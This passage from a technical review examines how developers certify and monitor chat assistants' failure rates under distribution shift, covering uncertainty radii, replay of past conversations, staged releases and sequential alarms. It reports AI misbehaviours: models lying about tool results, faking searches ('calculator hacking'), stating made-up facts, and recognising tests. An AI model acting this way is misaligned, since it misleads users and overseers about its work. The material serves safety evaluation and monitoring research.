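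Lévy-Prokhorov sets let every input move by up to $\varepsilon$ and a fraction $\rho$ of inputs move anywhere. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses them for planning in changed environments, building on *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025). A chat assistant's developer could use such a set by testing each prompt with all its small rewordings and counting them together as one trial. If all 3,000 trials passed, $p_D$ would be at most 0.1% plus $\rho$. But each prompt may have millions of small rewordings, and the developer would have to check them all.

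### Recent uses with language models

The total variation formula has spread to language models because it requires little. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies it to models that either solve a reasoning problem or decline. If the model and the checker work the same way in testing and deployment, the distance between the test problems and the deployment problems is enough to bound the increase in risk. The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a risk above it.

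*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) divides language models' calls to software tools into roles and adds a separate total variation penalty for each role. It also notes that an overall limit protects small groups poorly even without any shift.

Other researchers measure harm on the worst prompts. *SHARP* (2026) scored social harm in models' answers to 901 prompts and averaged the worst 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69, DeepSeek-Chat 5.73 and Mistral-Large 5.99. Models that differ this much on their worst answers could still have similar average scores across all prompts. Each worst-5% score averages only about 45 answers. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), estimating the average over a worst share $\alpha$ can take $1/\alpha$ times as many samples as estimating an ordinary average to the same accuracy, or 20 times as many for the worst 5%.

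Small groups also make it easy to mistake luck for improvement. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined prompts that developers had optimised to raise a model's accuracy on its worst group. On a dataset of online comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 0.019, less than the 0.027 that chance alone would produce on average. On another dataset, 17 gains were statistically significant, but none remained so when the same examples were divided into ten random groups.

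*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how cautious a worst-case bound can be. The researchers study question-answering systems that must answer at least a certain share of shifted questions while keeping errors below a limit. In 1,024 simulated settings, the worst-case baseline certified none. A method that knew the exact importance weights certified 583, and one that estimated them certified 8, with no false certificates from either. When the researchers moved from one real question-answering collection to another based on news articles, their practical method also issued no certificate.

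### The radius is a choice

In the first example, 5.0 of the 5.1 percentage points came from the radius. The developer chose the radius, and nothing in the test could have shown that choice to be wrong. With a radius of 2%, the same 3,000 answers would have given a certificate of 2.1%. A developer who has to meet a 1% standard has an obvious reason to choose a radius of 0.9%. On this view, the certificate moves the uncertainty about deployment into one number that few readers can judge, without reducing it.

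That last complaint is particularly fair for KL divergence. A rise in question marks from 50% to 72% of messages, as in the earlier example, is enough to use up a radius of 0.1. Ten independent changes of that size would require a radius of 1, which raises the bound to 22%, and seventy would raise it to 100%. Li and colleagues criticise many uncertainty sets as "modeled after mathematical convenience". Cauchois and colleagues say that perhaps the most glaring question they leave open is how to find the right level of robustness.

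The objection is correct, but it applies to every method that extends a result from T to D without data from D. The two assistants with identical test records show that the developer has to assume something. If the developer can justify a radius, publishing it is better than silently assuming it is zero.

### Radii fitted to past shifts

The most natural basis for choosing the radius is experience. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets the radius from historical data or expert estimates of how likely various changes are. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a high quantile of past forecasting errors. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius by checking how often the resulting certificates would have held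 on earlier batches of data.

A developer with a record of earlier releases could turn this into a probability. Suppose the developer measured the distance between test and deployment for each of $k$ releases, and the next release is no more unusual than they were. Its distance then exceeds the largest of the past ones with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. Three earlier releases therefore give 75% confidence, and 95% takes 19, before allowing for errors in the test or in the measured distances.

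Cauchois and colleagues don't need a history because they look for variation inside the test data. They find large groups of inputs on which the model does worst, then choose a radius that would protect those groups. If the model passes every test, the pass/fail verdicts don't vary, so the method would suggest a radius of zero.

There is some evidence that observed shifts can help bound unobserved ones. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) analysed projects that repeated the same studies at many sites. On the paper's standardised measures, the change in participants' characteristics was generally an upper limit on the conditional shift, which researchers usually cannot observe. If the same held for chatbots, a developer could use unlabelled messages to choose a radius for changes in behaviour as well. However, the result may not hold when users try to make a chatbot fail, because nobody at those sites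 was trying to make the studies fail.

Even without an attacker, one past change may be a poor guide to the next. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, the prompt-template study described earlier, formal wording barely changed the error rate. A radius fitted to that change would not have prepared a developer for the step-by-step template, which raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) finds that fitted radii can make bounds more reliable in inventory and investment problems, but do not automatically make them smaller or lead to better decisions.

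Attackers who adapt after release undermine this approach more seriously, because they look for whatever the new model gets wrong and so are not a random draw from past releases. Even if weights never exceeded 100 in earlier releases, a jailbreak that spreads from one in ten million messages to one in 1,000 has a weight of 10,000.

Total variation holds up better, because its radius can stand for the share of messages that attackers send. If that share is at most $s$ and everyone else's messages follow T, then

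$$p_D\le(1-s)p+s,$$

whatever the attackers write and however often they change it. The developer can try to keep $s$ small by limiting how many messages each account may send. However, attackers can open more accounts, and other customers may copy an attack that works, so $s$ can also grow in response to the model's weaknesses. The formula also assumes that every attack succeeds. With $s=5\%$ the bound is 5.1%, far too high for the gravest harms.

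### Reporting the largest radius that passes

A developer who doesn't want to choose a radius can set the highest acceptable failure rate and find the largest radius at which the worst-case failure rate stays within it. *The s-value* (2021) introduced a measure of this kind for statistical findings, based on the smallest shift in distribution that would reverse the sign of an estimate. Li and colleagues report the smallest group size at which a model's worst-case performance is still acceptable.

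After 3,000 test prompts with no failures, the chat assistant meets a 1% failure limit up to a total variation radius of 0.9 percentage points, a weight cap of 10 or a KL radius of 0.014. The weight cap means that the assistant fails at most 1% of the time on any group of messages that makes up at least a tenth of the test stock. The KL radius is so small that raising the share of messages with question marks from 50% to about 58% would reach it.

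Reporting these figures removes the temptation to pick a convenient radius and makes it easier to compare two models tested on the same stock. An adaptive attacker cannot make the report false, because the report contains no claim about where D will be. For the same reason, a regulator cannot tell from the report alone whether the assistant is safe to release. Someone still has to judge whether attackers could supply 0.9% of messages, which seems quite possible for a popular free product.

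A larger passing radius is good evidence that a model tolerates ordinary drift, but much weaker evidence that it resists attack, because larger shifts in text often take attackers no more effort than smaller ones. For example, copying a jailbreak from a forum takes almost no effort, however unusual its wording is.

A threshold fixed before release has the same weakness. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested systems that act only when confident enough, using 16 deliberately unfavourable sequences of medical and mathematical questions. A simple fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 14 of the sequences, and two standard methods of setting the threshold in advance each exceeded it in four. The paper's own method, which updates as results arrive, never exceeded the limit, but it did not act at all in nine of the sequences.

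## Testing on deployment traffic, before and after release

Distance penalties, weights and uncertainty sets are meant to correct for a test drawn from the wrong distribution. The developer can instead draw the test inputs from deployment. Before release, these inputs have to come from conversations with an earlier version of the assistant. After release, the developer can judge a random sample of the new version's answers to users.

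### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers, tests the first approach on ChatGPT. Suppose a company has model Y in service and wants to release model X. The researchers pick user messages at random from Y's recent conversations, delete everything after each message, and have X write the next reply. An automated grader checks these replies for a fixed list of misbehaviours, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often X will misbehave. After release, the same grader checks X's real replies to measure how accurate the forecast was.

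If the chat assistant's developer replays 3,000 random messages from the previous version's customers and finds no failures, the developer can use the usual formula to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% on that traffic. Extending the certificate to deployment still requires a linking assumption, but a milder one than before, because next month's customers are more likely to write like last month's customers than like red-teamers.

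The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 misbehaviours, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool results. They compared the replay forecasts with forecasts from two simpler methods. One assumed that each misbehaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, similar to a red-team stock.

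### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts, though there were only 13 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the median error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

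| Test | Replay | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, 13 large changes | 12 right | 7 right (challenging prompts) |
| Direction of change, all 27 comparable cases | 20 right | 16 right (challenging prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, 9 misbehaviours | 6 | 3 (challenging prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, 20 misbehaviours | 11 | 9 (unchanged rates) |

The last row is the least favourable to replay. Averaged over all 20 misbehaviours, replay did not score better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). Its results on two common misbehaviours largely offset each other. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in 207 of every 100,000 replies, which was closer to replay's forecast of 198 than to the previous model's rate of 65. But it presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, which was closer to the previous rate of 268 than to replay's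 forecast of 127.

Replay did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is useful because large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. If the chat assistant's developer allowed for an underestimate that large, the 0.1% certificate would become 2.1%.

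OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered", but the paper qualifies that description. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors. Each p-value below is the chance of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good.

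| Version of the forecasts | p, against unchanged rates | p, against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts in the first row could have informed a release decision, and they did not clearly beat either simpler method. The paper says the final 0.047 should not be called confirmatory.

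### Errors from the simulator and errors from changed traffic

Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate at which X fails when it replies to Y's conversations. The error of the forecast then has two parts:

$$p_D-r(X\to Y)=\underbrace{p_D-r(X\to X)}_{\text{imperfect simulator}}+\underbrace{r(X\to X)-r(X\to Y)}_{\text{different conversations}}$$

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could replay its own conversations and measure both parts of the error as ratios. They found that the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the simulator's errors arose mainly because it generated replies with different software from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this.

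This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator but can't stop customers from changing. But the evidence comes from successive versions of one product, released within months of each other, and the researchers warn against assuming that replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, so the researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

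Tools are harder to simulate because an agent may make hundreds of calls to files, websites and other programs whose contents have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, shown one of each, mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

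Replay also largely avoids evaluation awareness. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations. Unprompted reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, compared with 0.8% to 76% in traditional evaluations.

Outsiders don't have a company's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 times to 2.44 times, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. This makes WildChat useful for a rough audit, but its conversations are with older ChatGPT models, and the researchers are unsure whether it would work as well for other companies' models.

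### What replay cannot guarantee

The replayed traffic excludes business customers, people who keep their data out of training and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. The assistant from the earlier example, which fails on half the messages with attached documents, would pass such a replay easily.

Replay also tests only one reply from the new model in each conversation, and the old model wrote any earlier replies. Suppose the new assistant is more easily persuaded and gives in on the fifth request. In replay, it receives a fifth request only after the old model has refused four times, but a customer who had received softer replies from the new model might have asked for something else. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but those forecasts concerned average users. Attackers adapt much more than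 average users do, and old conversations contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a replay of 200,000 messages, a behaviour at that rate occurs once on average and has a 37% chance of not appearing. Certifying that a behaviour is rarer than that would take about 600,000 messages in which it never appears.

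Despite these gaps, replay tests ordinary use much better than prompts written to provoke failures do, and developers can use both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations with "representative prompts" as well as challenging ones.

### Staged release as a random sample

A developer with no earlier product has no past conversations to replay, but can first release the assistant to a small random group of customers. If the developer judges 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from this group and finds no failures, the 0.1% certificate applies directly to $p_D$ for that stage. The customers must not be volunteers, since people who sign up for trials may use the assistant differently. It is also best to take only one conversation from each customer, because several from the same customer would form a cluster.

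The size of the next stage determines how much harm could still occur despite the certificate. If the developer judges all $n$ conversations in a stage and finds no failures, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. A next stage $g$ times as large could therefore contain up to about $3g$ failures on average. That is about 30 failures if each stage is ten times as large as the last, and about six if each stage is twice as large. Going from 3,000 conversations to ten million takes four steps with tenfold growth and twelve with doubling.

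A staged release still needs the linking assumption that D stays the same as the product grows. This is plausible for ordinary customers but much less so for attackers, who have little reason to study an assistant that few people can use.

### Fresh audits of live traffic

The developer can keep sampling from D instead of assuming that it stays the same. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this idea to electricity grids. Operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage is slow, so they use a quick approximation to decide which outages can go without one. But the approximation can fail when a new control program runs the grid in unfamiliar ways.

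At each control decision, Manoharan's method draws a fresh random sample of outages and runs the full calculation on them. It uses the results to find the largest group of outages with low risk scores whose overload rate it can certify as acceptable, then runs the full calculation on every outage outside that group. The certificate holds however much the grid has changed, because the only randomness it relies on is the choice of sample. If the quick approximation is bad, the method skips fewer outages and needs more computation, but the certificate remains valid.

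In a test on a model grid with 1,354 nodes, the limit on the overload rate among skipped outages was 15%. After the control program changed, the rate was 67% with a threshold based on past data and 1.1% with the audited method, which calculated 47% of the outages in full. In a second test, on a grid with 300 nodes, the rates were 16.6% and 4.3%, but the audited method had to calculate 84% of the outages in full.

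The chat assistant's developer could similarly judge a random 3,000 answers every day. If all are clean, each day gets a 0.1% certificate at 95% confidence, with no assumption about how customers have changed. For all 365 certificates in a year to be true together with 95% probability, the developer would need about 8,900 clean answers a day. The main difference from the grid is that an operator can calculate an outage before it happens, whereas customers have usually read an answer before anyone judges it.

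### How many new labels recalibration takes

When an audit shows that a certificate no longer holds, the developer must recalibrate on new data. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measured how much data this takes for a system that answers only when confident enough to keep its error rate below 10%. The researchers moved Llama-3.1-8B from one multiple-choice test to another and set the confidence threshold using only labelled questions from the new test.

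| Labelled questions from the new test | Questions the system could answer |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

With only 25 new test questions, the system could not answer anything, because certifying an error rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence takes at least 29 questions, even with no mistakes. Adding the old test's data helped only when new questions were scarce. With the combined data, the system could answer 33% of questions when the test included 25 new ones, but only 42% when it included 500.

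These numbers are small because the target is lenient. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 answers with no failures, and a good assistant may still miss the certificate by chance. One with a true failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without a failure. Priye and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10% takes 179 labels if the true rate is 5%. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 labels per group, or 13,407 if the true rate is 9%.

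By the same calculation, certifying the chat assistant at a limit of 0.1% takes about 19,400 judged answers when its true rate is 0.05%, and roughly 600,000 when it is 0.09%. A developer who wants to renew certificates with few judged answers therefore needs an assistant whose true rate is well below the limit.

### Checking continuously without false alarms

If a developer runs an ordinary 95% test on new results every day and the failure rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 79% after 30 tests on separate data. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried a common version of this practice, a rolling test on recent results, on two datasets. The test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

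*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a test that raises an alarm when a lower limit on the failure rate in use exceeds an upper limit on the failure rate in the original test plus a tolerance. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, which is correct at every moment at once with a stated probability. The developer can therefore check after every answer and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

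The alarm responds to harmful changes and ignores harmless ones. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits, the only change that consistently hurt the classifier was a slight shift or distortion of the digit, even though it looks like the mildest change to a person.

One way to build such tests is through betting. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses a simple form of the bet. The developer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the failure rate is above a limit $\tau$. After each judged answer, the money is multiplied by

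$$1+\lambda(L-\tau),$$

where $L$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the failure rate is at or below $\tau$, the bet is fair or unfavourable. A result known as Ville's inequality then says that the money has at most a one in $A$ chance of ever reaching $A$ dollars. Raising the alarm at 20 dollars limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, no matter how long the developer keeps watching.

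### The delay when the failure rate doubles

Take a limit of 0.1%, and suppose the true rate doubles to 0.2% just as the test begins. The best bet for this case has $\lambda$ close to 1, so each failure doubles the money and each acceptable answer costs about 0.1% of it. The logarithm of the money then grows on average by

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.002\,\|\,0.001)=0.002\ln 2+0.998\ln\frac{0.998}{0.999}\approx0.000387$$

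per judged answer. Since $\ln 20\approx3.0$, the alarm takes about $3.0/0.000387\approx7{,}700$ judged answers. The exact average lies between 7,700 and 9,500, because the last failure usually takes the money past 20 dollars.

If the developer judges one conversation in 100, about 770,000 conversations will have taken place by then, about 1,500 of them containing a failure. The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that its method detects shifts sooner when they are more harmful.

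| New failure rate | Judged answers before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.11% | about 620,000 |
| 0.2% | about 7,700 |
| 1% | about 210 |

Each row uses the best bet for that rate, which the developer won't know in advance. The developer can instead split the dollar equally among ten different bets. If one of them is the best bet for the doubled rate, splitting adds at most about 6,000 answers to the delay.

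A more serious problem is that the failure rate may rise to twice the limit long after the test begins. The money shrinks while the assistant is working well. After 10,000 judged answers at a failure rate of 0.05%, the developer would typically need 17,000 more answers at twice the limit to recover the losses. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for drifting traffic has a similar weakness, because it tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, and a long good record hides a recent decline.

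The standard remedy is to top the money up to one dollar whenever it falls below that. With endless top-ups, a false alarm will come eventually, so the guarantee becomes that, on average, at least $A$ judged answers pass before one occurs. If the developer sets $A$ to a million, detecting a doubled failure rate takes about 36,000 judged answers. This choice is cautious because, when failures are rare, false alarms are usually much rarer than the guarantee allows.

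### Spending labels where they help most

The developer can shorten the delay by judging few answers in normal times and many more after a suspicious result. Cao proves a limit on such schemes. If a monitor judges a share $b$ of answers in normal times and uses only its own earlier verdicts to decide when to judge more, then for large $A$ its worst-case delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln A}{\mathrm{kl}(r\,\|\,\tau)}+\frac1b$$

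conversations, where $r$ is the new failure rate. The second term is the wait for the next judged answer. Whether any scheme achieves this limit is still an open question.

A monitor can avoid that wait by watching the inputs, which it can observe without judging any answers, and judging more answers when the inputs change. But a change in inputs doesn't justify an alarm by itself. Cao tested a model that predicts income from US census data. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in Washington, DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota, compared with 17.1% in California. Finding out which change was harmful required judging the answers. Another drawback is that the monitor may request judgments on nearly every answer after a harmless change in inputs.

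An automated judge reduces the need for human labels, but *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a finding that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can at most halve the number needed. The judge can also change, for example when its supplier updates it, and this would look like a change in the assistant. *Who Drifted* therefore runs a second test on a separate set of "anchor" items to detect changes in the judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's method and aims to detect harmful changes sooner while still limiting false alarms.

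### Failures that must not happen even once

The betting test cannot raise an alarm until the assistant fails, whatever the bet. With the bet that doubles the money, it takes at least five failures to turn one dollar into 20. With a bolder bet, the first failure could be enough. If the developer judges only one conversation in 100, the first failure it sees will on average be about the hundredth that customers have experienced.

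That may be acceptable for rude replies, since the developer can apologise and fix the assistant, but not for working instructions for a poison, because the user still has them after the assistant is withdrawn. A smaller first stage is less likely to produce such an answer, but it is also less likely to reveal the problem. If one conversation in a million leads to such an answer, a stage of 3,000 conversations has a 99.7% chance of producing none, and ten million later conversations would produce about ten.

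For these failures, the developer has to act before the answer reaches anyone. One option is to have a judge check every answer and block the harmful ones. This protection is limited by the judge's sensitivity, which the developer can measure on confirmed failures as before. A new kind of harmful answer may be harder for the judge to catch.

Replay is safer than a staged release because no customer receives the replies. The developer could replay three million old messages and, if all the replies were clean, certify a failure rate of at most one in a million on that traffic. The OpenAI researchers also suggest replaying more of the messages likely to cause trouble and then correcting for that choice, much like the reweighting described earlier. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because nobody could have used it in the old conversations.
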